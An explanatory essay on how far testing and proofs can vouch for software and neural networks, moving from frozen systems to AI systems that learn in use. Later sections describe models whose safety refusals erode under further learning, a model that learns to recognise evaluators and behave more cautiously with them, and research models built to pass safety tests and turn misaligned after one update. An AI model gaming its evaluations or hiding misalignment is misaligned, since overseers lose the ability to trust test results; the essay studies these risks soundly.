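A mathematical proof can cover every input in a chosen region without anyone testing each one. For neural networks, this works as long as the weights are fixed.

In a common type of network, each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Suppose such a network has two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1. One unit computes x − y and the other y − x, each replacing a negative result with zero, and the network outputs the sum of the two results. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

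The engineer might start with the largest value each unit can produce on its own. This is 1 for both, so the output is at most 2. This bound is too loose because the two units can never reach 1 together. So the engineer splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least as large as y, the second unit gives zero, and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If y is larger, the first unit gives zero, and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every possible pair of inputs, so the output never exceeds 1.

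A verification program does the same on a larger scale. It computes bounds for every unit, and where they are too loose, it picks a unit and analyzes the on and off cases separately. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the rule) or no answer in the time allowed. In the worst case, the number of on/off patterns doubles with each unit. Good bounds are therefore essential to rule out most patterns without checking them.

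The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as a sharp left turn or no turn. Each has 300 units, which can form up to 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns. Guy Katz and colleagues examined these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). For most of them, they proved that the network never reports that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds. They also found a counterexample to another desired property. Some of their proofs took more than a day of computing.

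The ACAS Xu networks are now a routine test in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verification programs. The best entrants settle nearly all the ACAS Xu questions within the time limit of about two minutes each. In 2022 the organisers added VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, which is still thousands of times smaller than the biggest language models. The questions about VGG-16 are also narrow. Each is about whether small changes to one particular picture can change its label, and in the easiest ones only a single pixel may vary. A proof covers a huge number of pictures, all of which look much like the original.

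Writing the property down may be harder than proving it. An engineer can express "never report that there is no conflict when an aircraft is straight ahead" in numbers, but nobody can yet do this for "never give harmful medical advice". Littlewood and Strigini raise two further problems in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). The proof may contain a mistake, and even a correct proof applies to a mathematical description of the system, which may not match the real system. They expected better tools to reduce the first problem but thought the second would remain.

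A proof about a neural network also depends on the exact weights. In the example with x and y, suppose someone doubles the weights of the first unit, so that it computes 2x − 2y. With x = 1 and y = 0, the output is now 2, which breaks a rule that the engineer had proved for the original weights.

### What a clean record is worth

Testers can also run the system on a random sample of the inputs it will meet in use and calculate how often it could be failing. Suppose it fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. It gets through one run with probability 1 − p, and through n runs in a row with probability

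(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a long clean record is very unlikely. Statisticians usually set the limit at 5%, and rule out any p that would make the clean record less likely than that. The largest p that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore

p ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 runs. The 95% describes the method's reliability. If the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty such tests would have no failures. If the tester had planned 3,000 runs and one failed, the bound would rise to about 0.16%.

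This calculation is the same whether the system has a thousand possible inputs or 2¹²⁸, so sampling works for systems far too large for the other two methods, including language models. But sampling only puts an upper bound on the failure rate, and does not identify which inputs cause failures. At a failure rate just under 0.1%, a system used a million times a day would fail nearly a thousand times daily. Someone who wants the system to fail can also search for the inputs that cause failures and use only those.

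The calculation also holds only if the tester draws inputs from the operating distribution, the mix of inputs the system receives in real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can seem reliable to one user and unreliable to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into the rate for another. The tester must also recognise failures. If the marker notices only half of the wrong answers, 3,000 apparently clean runs give a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

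Littlewood and Strigini prefer another way to express the same evidence. They start with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate and ask how long the system is likely to keep working. After T hours without a failure, the probability that it survives another t hours is

T / (T + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but a 95% chance of surviving only about another 53. Someone who already has good reasons to trust the system may be more optimistic, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons. In one example, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours wants an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure. To reach that conclusion, the observer essentially has to believe the system has that chance before the test begins.

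### A billion hours and 275 million miles

Safety rules for some aircraft equipment require less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Establishing this rate by the 3/n rule would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

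In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

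One way engineers have tried to get round this is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions give. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran each of 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Engineers could try to measure how often versions fail together in a particular system, but such failures are so rare that measuring them would take as much testing as before.

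Another idea is to keep removing bugs until the program is good enough. Progress slows because testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini report data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Simulation is more promising, at least for systems that don't need to act very often. A flight computer handles perhaps ten inputs a second, so it is hard to test much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would cover more than a million years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed two decades after their first paper that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then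 whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

Cars show the same problem with less extreme numbers. When the RAND Corporation published Kalra and Paddock's report *Driving to Safety* in 2016, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, self-driving cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show that they were at least as safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the same figure, taken from the report. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

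That is also the most favourable case, because a fleet as safe as human drivers would probably have some deaths over that distance. To measure its death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take around 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injury rates are much easier to test because injuries are more common. Human drivers had 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so less than four million miles without an injury would be enough.

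In an engineers' mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one participant asked why the fleet should have only a hundred cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. This is a fair criticism of the 400-year figure, but a fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads has already been released, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could show before release. Fourteen years is also a long time to keep a car's software unchanged. Strigini (2025), in the same discussion, pointed out that the argument assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Waymo passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025, but it drove them with many versions of its software. Whether those miles can be added together depends on how much we can infer about one version from the record of the previous one.

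### What freezing buys

A frozen system is much easier to repair, because engineers can reproduce its failures. If a deterministic program crashes on a certain input, it will crash on that input again tomorrow. To find the cause, an engineer can change one part of the input at a time until the crash goes away. If a frozen system answers at random, the engineer may have to repeat the input a thousand times, but the failure rate will stay the same throughout. The valve controller with the counter, by contrast, might fail once, then pass when the engineer restarts it and tries the same input, because the restart has set the counter back to zero.

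Results about a frozen system also stay true. Lanus and Freeman observe that a deterministic program that has passed a test should keep passing it unless someone changes the code. Likewise, a proof about a fixed network remains valid. But the operating distribution can change. If a valve controller passed 3,000 tests drawn from normal winter operation, those results remain correct in summer, but the 0.1% bound may not apply if the tank is full much more often. The tester can draw a new sample from summer conditions and keep any old results for conditions that still occur.

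Because a frozen system stays the same, test results from different people and dates can be combined. If three laboratories each complete 1,000 independent runs without a failure, each can claim a failure rate below 0.3%, and together they can claim one below 0.1%. Test results can also be combined with proofs. If engineers have proved that a network behaves correctly in a region that accounts for 90% of its use, they need to test only the other 10%. If 3,000 runs there produce no failures, they can claim a failure rate below 0.1% for that part and below 0.01% overall, which would have taken 30,000 runs without the proof.

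This pooling is not justified if the failure rate may have changed between tests. Butler and Finelli mention in a footnote that engineers would then have to estimate the rate separately for every moment they care about, each time putting the system into a state it might be in at that moment and sampling again. They treat this as a reason for even greater pessimism about flight computers, whose designers at least know the possible states in advance.

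## What changes when a system learns in use?

Developers have a good reason to let systems learn in use, because a frozen model gets out of date as the world changes. Diethe, Borchert and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning in Practice*, point out that tests at deployment lose their validity as the incoming data change, and they propose systems that keep updating themselves. But when a system updates itself, old test results may be out of date because the system has changed as well as its inputs.

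### The history becomes part of the input

Suppose the valve controller gets a memory, so that its response may depend on every input it has received so far. Eight tests no longer cover its behaviour. Each step brings one of eight input combinations, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 possible sequences of two steps and 8²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁸ sequences of twenty. Testing all the twenty-step sequences at a billion a second would take about 36 years. Adding one more step would raise that to nearly 300 years, and a controller that reads its inputs every second passes step twenty within its first half-minute.

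This count is a worst case, because different histories can leave a system in the same state. The controller with the counter has only eleven states that matter, from no openings to "ten or more". An engineer who could set and read the counter would need 11 × 8 = 88 tests. But a chatbot's notes or a neural network's weights can keep a trace of almost every event, so few histories lead to exactly the same state.

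Testing a system that learns in use means testing how it behaves after different experiences. In *Scenario-Based Testing of Online Learning Programs*, Demougeot, Trouilhet and colleagues distinguish testing a model from testing the program that builds it. To test the program, they choose a property that the experience should have and a property that the resulting behaviour should then have. Each test case is a sequence of experiences followed by one or more questions.

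Demougeot and colleagues tried this on a program that learns which devices a user likes to connect. In one scenario, the user's favourite device disappeared and came back, and the program correctly chose it again in about 90 of 100 runs. In another, the user paired an ordinary keyboard with the room's loudspeaker, and the phone's virtual keyboard with the phone's speaker. When the virtual keyboard then disappeared, the program should have chosen the room's loudspeaker, but in about 90 of 100 runs it chose the phone's speaker. Testing only the first scenario would have missed this fault. They wrote their scenarios by hand and acknowledge that this can easily lead to oversights.

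### The order of events matters

Two histories with the same contents can also leave a system in different states. Consider an alarm that stores one number, w, which starts at 0. After each reading x, the alarm moves w halfway towards the reading, and it sounds whenever w exceeds 0.6. The update rule is

new w = w + ½(x − w)

The table follows w through two histories, each with two readings of 1 and two of 0.

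| Readings | w after 1st | w after 2nd | w after 3rd | w after 4th | Alarm at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.19 | silent |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | sounding |

After four readings, w equals x₄/2 + x₃/4 + x₂/8 + x₁/16, so the latest reading counts eight times as much as the earliest. Two 1s and two 0s can arrive in six different orders, and the alarm is sounding at the end of only two: 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1. Someone who knows only that two of the four readings were high cannot tell whether the alarm is sounding.

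Order doesn't affect every learner. If w were the plain average of all readings so far, it would be 0.5 after any of the six orders. Neural networks are more like the alarm, because each batch of examples moves the weights from wherever the last batch left them. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which the order of the examples substantially changed how image classifiers trained. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) hypothesizes that order matters because the effects of consecutive examples add up when they push the weights in the same direction, whereas pushes in random directions mostly cancel.

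Developers usually shuffle training examples, but a system that learns in use gets them in whatever order its users provide. A tax assistant that learns from its conversations will get questions about little except tax returns in the weeks before the deadline. Yet *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) criticized common evaluations of continual learning for disregarding the order of tasks. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) examines task order more closely and cites work by Nguyen and colleagues that relates error rates partly to the total difference between consecutive tasks over the whole sequence.

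### New learning overwrites old

Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. This happens because the same weights store both, so an update that improves the new skill may make the old one worse.

A two-weight example shows how this could affect safety. Suppose a chatbot scores each request and refuses if the score is above 0.6. It adds 0.7 if the request mentions hacking and 0.3 if the user wants to attack someone else's computer. A request for help with an attack has both features and scores 1, so the chatbot refuses it. A security engineer's harmless question that mentions hacking scores 0.7, so the chatbot refuses that too. Users object, and the chatbot learns from each harmless question by moving that question's score halfway towards 0. These questions lack the attack feature, so only the weight for hacking changes.

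| Harmless questions learned from | Weight for hacking | Weight for attacks | Harmless question | Request for an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7, refuses | 1.0, refuses |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.35, answers | 0.65, refuses |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.3 | 0.175, answers | 0.475, answers |

After one update, the chatbot handles both requests correctly and would satisfy a tester, but after the next it helps the attacker. Weights of 0 and 1 would have handled both requests, so the model had enough capacity to learn the new lesson and keep the old one. It forgot the old one because none of its new examples involved an attack, so nothing raised the second weight to make up for the fall in the first.

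Fazl Barez points out in a post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that training a system to refuse harmful requests changes the same weights as the rest of its training, so later learning can gradually overwrite it. He imagines a coding assistant whose users sometimes push back when it refuses. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so an assistant that learns from users' satisfaction would learn to give in more often, even if no one attacked it. Learning can also give a system a dangerous skill that an earlier test found it lacked. The same assistant might become good at exploiting vulnerabilities by working with security researchers who discuss them.

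These scenarios are hypothetical, but something similar happens when developers give a finished model more training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines chat models that refuse nearly all harmful requests until they are trained further on harmless examples. According to the paper, the new training disrupts an internal mechanism that routes harmful requests to refusals. This would also explain why developers can restore the refusals afterwards. Such training is a deliberate, one-off step, so it is only indirect evidence about systems that learn continuously.

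Testing a system's current behaviour may not show how easily an update could change it. Suppose two models each multiply their input by two weights, p and q. In the first model both weights are 1, while in the second p is 10 and q is 0.1. Both return every input unchanged, so no test of their answers can distinguish them. Suppose each model then takes one step of gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, on the input 1 with 0 as the correct answer. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. With a step size of 0.1, the first model's weights both become 0.9, so it returns 0.81 times its input. The second model's weights become 9.99 and −0.9, so it returns about −9 times its input.

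*Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that a language model can appear completely aligned with its developers' intentions in testing and become misaligned after a single harmless update. The researchers deliberately built models that passed conventional evaluations of safety, honesty and privacy and then changed in this way, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such models.

### Outputs affect later inputs

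The alarm has no influence on its readings, but many systems affect the data they receive next. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Even a frozen model can change its operating distribution in this way. If the model also learns, the changed data then change the model.

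Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on D(θ). A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that results from its own use. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model back.

Video recommendations are a simple example, which Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses to study repeated retraining. A platform displays a video more prominently if it expects people to watch it for longer. Suppose the video's quality earns it 10 minutes of watching, and each predicted minute adds half a minute:

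watch time = 10 + 0.5 × prediction

Suppose people watch for 10 minutes, plus half a minute for each minute the platform predicts. If it predicts 10 minutes, they watch for 15. It retrains and predicts 15, and they watch for 17.5. The predictions approach 20, which is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. At 20, the prediction is exactly right, although it causes half the watching. If each predicted minute added a full minute, there would be no stable point, and the prediction would rise by 10 minutes with each retraining.

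Retraining can also repeat a cycle without ever settling. In a toy example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least ½, and 1 otherwise. The model could be a traffic app that predicts whether a road will be jammed. If it predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the road is clear. After retraining on that data, the app predicts a clear road, so drivers take it and the road jams. Each new version fits the latest data perfectly but is wrong as soon as people use it.

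Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how sharply that function's slope can change. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

A stable point may also be a bad one. Suppose a shop gives a product s metres of shelf, which costs s²/2, and each metre earns d, which depends on demand. The profit is s × d − s²/2. If demand stays fixed, the best choice is s = d. But a bigger display attracts more customers, so d is 0.75 × s. The shop begins with 8 metres, sees that d is 6, and cuts the shelf to 6 metres. Then d falls to 4.5, and the shop cuts the shelf again. Every cut is the best response to the latest data, yet the profit falls from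 16 to 9 and eventually to 0, when the shelf is gone. Having no shelf is a stable point, but it is the worst choice available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods that look for stable points can end up at the model with the highest performative risk, even when they meet the condition for settling.

The systems in these examples are versioned, because the developer retrains them in separate steps, but an adapting system can go through the same loop continuously. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes this kind of feedback in language-model systems that keep improving themselves, where an update can change the data for later training. Agents, which are AI systems that take actions on their own, influence their inputs even more directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that such a system may choose its next input itself, for instance by deciding which tool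 to use. Test inputs collected before release will not include many of the situations the system later creates for itself.

### Copies of one release grow apart

If each copy of a system learns from its own user, the copies start out identical and then diverge. For example, if two alarms from the same factory receive the readings 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, one ends up silent and the other sounding. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect AI systems to diverge for the same reason, as they encounter different users, tasks and tool results.

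If a system makes random choices, copies of it may become different even when their users are identical. The program that Demougeot and colleagues tested tries an alternative connection about 10% of the time and learns from the user's reaction. Two copies that try different alternatives receive different feedback.

Learning in use weakens the sampling arguments that work for frozen systems. If one copy in a hundred has drifted into a bad state, a tester who examines a single copy has a 99% chance of missing the problem, however many tests they run on it. By the 3/n rule, they would have to examine about 300 randomly chosen copies and find nothing wrong to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad. That result would apply only to the copies as they were when examined.

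Developers can keep the copies alike by having them share one memory or one set of weights. But then one user's conversations can affect every other user. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that goals and values could spread between copies through shared memory.

Copies that have grown apart can become similar again. If both alarms start receiving the same readings, the gap between their values of w halves each time, falling from 0.5625 to about 0.0005 after ten readings. Hardt finds the same pattern in retraining. If two platforms begin by predicting 0 and 40 minutes for the same video, under the earlier formula the gap shrinks from 40 minutes to 20, then 10, then 5. So further learning may erase earlier differences between copies as well as old skills.

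### Testing the system can change it

A system that learns in use may also learn from its tests, so testing it may change it. Menzies, Cukic and Singh, who worked with NASA on software testing, had a slogan for this: "Using the hammer changes the hammer" (*Testing Systems That Change*, 2000).

Suppose an engineer tests a new alarm by giving it a reading of 1. Its w goes from 0 to 0.5, and it stays silent. The engineer repeats the test to make sure, w goes to 0.75, and the alarm sounds. Both results are correct, but the tests have changed the alarm, so the next user receives one that is already sounding.

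If the engineer tries to solve this by switching learning off during the test, w stays at 0 and the alarm never sounds, whatever the reading, so they would conclude that it was broken. This alarm is an extreme case because it responds only by learning. More often, a test with learning off still gives useful results about the system's current state, but misses anything that depends on how the system would change during the test.

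Demougeot and colleagues left random exploration on while they evaluated their program, which caused a related problem. In the scenario with the favourite device, the program failed about 10 of 100 runs because it was exploring, not because it had learned badly. In the speaker scenario, exploration made it pass about 10 runs despite the fault. Switching exploration off would show more clearly what the program had learned, but users would still get the version that explores.

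For AI systems, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest letting the system learn for a while in a simulated environment, pausing its learning for a test, and then letting it continue. The pause keeps the system from learning the test, but each test shows only how the system behaves at that point. In the history 1, 1, 0, 0, the alarm sounds after the second reading but is silent at the beginning and the end, so someone who checked only at those two times would miss it. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) warns that infrequent evaluation can miss undesirable changes, and recommends testing throughout learning where possible, although this takes more computing time.

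Frequent testing also carries a risk if learning stays on. Barez points out that the model then learns from the evaluations too, so it may learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe. It might also come to recognise the formal, systematic questions evaluators ask, and behave more cautiously with evaluators than with ordinary users.

The slides with the hammer slogan also say that testing changing systems is "not so hard", because a few random tests often reveal as much as many carefully chosen ones, and it may be practical to retest quickly after each change. Menzies and colleagues based this partly on simulations, in which about a third of cases needed fewer than 100 tests but 13% needed more than a million. They cautioned that their analysis covered average cases and was not meant for finding and removing faults in mission-critical systems. Quick retesting also assumes that the system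 stays unchanged long enough for someone to test it, and that there aren't too many different copies.

### Can a tester predict where learning will lead?

Since nobody can test every history, evaluators might study a sample of trajectories and use them to predict the rest. Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two possible obstacles, both taken from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change under a fixed rule.

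One obstacle is sensitivity to small differences. The alarm is easy to predict because gaps between states halve. A different update rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. Under this rule, small gaps double at every step. If we know the starting number to within a billionth, our prediction is useless after about 30 steps, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely would gain us only about ten more steps.

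In systems like this, a small gap g becomes roughly g × e^(λt) after t steps. The number λ, called a *Lyapunov exponent*, is ln 2 for the doubling rule and −ln 2 for the alarm. A positive λ is a sign of chaos. Weather is chaotic, which is why forecasts fail after a couple of weeks even though the physics is well understood. Randomness in the updates does not necessarily stop small gaps from growing, since random systems can have positive exponents too.

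Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, looked for this sensitivity in neural networks. They paused training at a chosen moment, copied the network, and changed the copy very slightly, sometimes in only one weight. Then they trained both on the same data in the same order, with every source of randomness removed. When they made the change early in training, the two networks reliably ended up with different solutions. They checked this by mixing the two sets of weights in various proportions, and the mixtures did worse than either network.

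The same change had much less effect later in training, and networks already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable. This is encouraging for deployed systems, which start from trained models, although more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. Kwok and colleagues also found that the gaps did not show the exponential growth that chaos theory would suggest. They trained the networks to about equal performance, so different weights did not mean worse test scores.

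The other obstacle is that a system may have several *attractors*, which are states or groups of states that it moves towards and then stays in. Suppose a chatbot keeps notes on whether a user prefers short or long answers. It follows the majority of its notes and, unless the user objects, adds another in favour of the length it just chose. If the first few notes favour short answers, that majority grows with every session in which the user doesn't object, and the same is true for long answers. A tester whose simulated users all begin with quick questions might run a thousand trajectories and never see the chatbot settle on long answers.

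A single example is enough to show that either obstacle exists. If two nearly identical copies end up behaving very differently after the same inputs, small differences matter, at least in that region. Such divergence alone does not prove chaos in the strict sense, since some networks diverged without exponential growth. One trajectory that settles somewhere new shows that there is another attractor.

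Ruling an obstacle out is much harder, because the claim covers every state the system could reach. Even if thousands of simulated trajectories all end well, the 3/n rule only gives an upper bound on the rate of bad endings in that simulation, and real users may start from states the simulation never visited. An attacker might also steer a system into a bad attractor, and Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that the system may stay there long after the attack ends.

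We can settle the question for a simple enough system, such as von Foerster's four-rule machine, by checking every state. The alarm has too many possible values of w to check, but we can prove that it has neither obstacle because its update rule halves every gap. Nobody has such a proof for a large language model with a memory.

No one has shown that these systems have the obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues call both obstacles "plausible" for AI systems that learn in use, because the updates are complicated and nonlinear, stored memories can reinforce themselves, and training can lead to many different end states. They leave the question of how common and serious the obstacles are to experiments, and they think developers may be able to design systems that avoid them.

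## Is the difference one of kind or of degree?

Learning systems forget, drift and grow apart, but a sceptic can accept all this and still deny that they need a category of their own. In the equations for an adapting system, f and u never change, and the history determines the state. So the learner and its update rule together make one fixed program, which takes a whole history where a frozen system takes a single query:

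output = F(history)

To test an adapting system, an engineer starts a fresh copy, feeds it a history and checks the last answer. If the system makes random choices, F gives the probabilities of its answers. On this view, an adapting system is a frozen one with very long inputs, so testing it is ordinary testing that takes more work.

Testing theorists already treat a history of inputs as a single input. In *Complexity of adaptive testing in scenarios defined extensionally*, Rodríguez, Rubio and Rubio (2026) study systems that reliably return to their starting configuration after every input, and they explain in a footnote that one such "input" can stand for a whole sequence. They also show that testing can be hard even when the system has no memory of earlier inputs. Their tester has a list of every version the system might be, some correct and some faulty, and wants the shortest plan that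 is certain to determine whether the system is correct. In their example, the system is a rover that must brake or turn before obstacles, and the list has thirteen versions. Two tests are enough if the tester starts with an obstacle at middle distance and uses the result to choose the next test. A tester who starts with a nearby obstacle may need three. When the system may respond to one input in several ways, finding the shortest plan is PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects to find a fast method for long lists.

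The sceptic can add that any device with a finite life has a finite number of histories. A valve controller that reads its inputs every second for a year can have 8^31,536,000 histories, a number with more than 28 million digits. That is too many to test, but so were the 2¹²⁸ cases for a program that adds two numbers, and nobody concluded from this that the program differs in kind from a valve.

### What a tester can learn from outside

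Edward Moore worked out much of the theory behind this argument in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He imagined an experimenter who can feed inputs to a machine and watch its outputs, but cannot open it. If the experimenter can reset the machine to its starting state and knows that it has at most m states, then its outputs for all input sequences of length 2m − 1 determine how it will respond to any input sequence.

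To see why, take two machines with at most m states each and pool their states, at most 2m in all. Sort the states into groups that give the same outputs for every single input, then for every sequence of two inputs, then three, and so on. Two states are separated at a given length only if some first input produces different outputs from them or leads them to states that were separated earlier. So if one round of sorting splits no group, no later round will. The pool starts as one group, each round before that adds at least one more, and 2m states can form at most 2m groups, so the splitting ends by length 2m − 1. If the two starting states are still in the same group then, the machines also behave alike on every longer sequence.

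Testing a machine is often easier than identifying an unknown one, because the tester has a specification to check it against. For the valve controller, the specification is the eight-row table. A machine with m states can reach each of its reachable states in at most m − 1 steps, so sequences of m inputs are enough to visit each one and try every input there.

| Most states the controller could have | Sequences needed to identify its behaviour | Sequences needed to check it against the table |
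|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8³ = 512 | 8² = 64 |
| 11 | 8²¹ ≈ 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 8¹¹ ≈ 8.6 × 10⁹ |
| 256 | 8⁵¹¹ ≈ 3 × 10⁴⁶¹ | 8²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²³¹ |

The controller that changes its rule after ten openings has eleven states. At a billion sequences a second, identifying it from scratch would take about 292 years, but checking it against the table would take less than nine seconds. Running the eight tests twice did not expose the counter, but sequences of eleven inputs are sure to. An engineer who knows the bound needs no other information about what is inside the controller.

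Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, extended this kind of checking to specifications with their own states. In his method, now called the W-method, the tester brings the machine to each state, applies each input there, and then applies short sequences whose outputs identify the state the machine has moved to. If the correct machine might have more states than the design, the tester must also precede these identifying sequences with every possible input sequence no longer than the number of extra states.

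Without extra states, the method needs few tests. Chow tried it with pencil and paper on a design for a graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs, and found eight errors. This took about 400 test sequences, whereas identifying a seven-state machine with 18 inputs from scratch would take 18¹³, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, sequences. In a process-control design, 48 sequences exposed a subtle error that a tester could have missed even after exercising every transition and every pair of consecutive transitions.

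The sceptic's best evidence comes from *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026). According to the paper, if an implementation passes the W-method's tests and has no more states than its specification, it gives the right outputs on every input, even though there are infinitely many. So memory alone does not make a system impossible to test exhaustively.

### When nobody knows the bound

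Chow left the maximum number of states to human judgement, and in all three of his trials he assumed that the correct version had no more states than the design. He also excluded counters that affect the order of operations. When these assumptions fail, the number of tests needed rises steeply. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests as proportional to n² × p^(e+1), where n is the number of states in the specification, p the number of inputs and e the number of extra states. With eight inputs, each extra state multiplies the number of tests by eight.

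Choosing the tests more cleverly does not avoid this. For any sequence of eleven inputs, there is an eleven-state controller that follows the table until it receives that sequence, then gives a wrong answer. Moore called such machines combination locks. A tester who skips any one of the 8¹¹ sequences cannot rule out the controller that fails on that sequence.

If the tester has no bound on the machine's number of states, no finite set of tests is enough, because a machine could count to one step past the longest test and then change. Counting past a billion steps takes only 30 bits of memory. Lee and Yannakakis show in *Conformance Testing* that for any test sequence one can build a faulty machine that passes it. They therefore assume a limit on the number of states, and also that the machine "does not change during the experiment". A learner can meet the second condition, in the sense that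 matters here, because its update rule stays the same while its state changes, so the real difficulty is the limit on states.

Hardware limits the number of states a system can have, but Peleska (2008) says in a tutorial on testing that this limit is far too large for practical use. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) calls the amount of research on bounded machines surprising, since a tester outside a sealed system usually has no sensible way to set a small bound. Each additional yes-or-no variable in the program can double the number of states.

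For a chatbot that keeps a single page of notes (2,000 characters at 8 bits each), the bound is 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁶, states. By Moore's theorem, the test sequences would need to be roughly that long, so nobody could finish even one. A large frozen system has too many tests to run them all, but each is quick, so a tester can run a sample. Sampling doesn't help when no single test can be finished, which counts against any claim by the sceptic that this is just more of the same.

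### When there is no way back

Moore's theorem also requires a machine that can be reset. Suppose a sealed controller responds to its first input by some unknown rule and then keeps the valve open whatever happens. A tester with one controller can learn one row of its original table but never the other seven. With eight identical controllers, the tester could learn the whole table. Moore proved a more general version of this limit. For some machines, an experimenter with several copies can tell any two starting states apart, but no experiment on a single copy can always determine which state it started in.

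A machine without a reset can still be testable if some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other, a condition Lee and Yannakakis assume. The controller with the counter fails this condition, because nothing that happens in the plant can undo ten openings. When a machine has a reset button but the button itself may be faulty, Lee and Yannakakis report that the only known efficient methods of building a complete test rely on random choices and succeed with high probability.

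Developers of AI systems are usually better off than Moore's experimenter because they can save a copy of the weights and the stored memory, run a test, and load the copy again. An outside tester who reaches the system over the internet may not be able to do this. Reloading also doesn't undo the system's effects on its surroundings, such as emails an agent has sent, changes it has made to a shared database, or changes in what its users expect.

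### What Turing's and Rice's theorems add

Some people think mathematics has already settled the matter. Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do.

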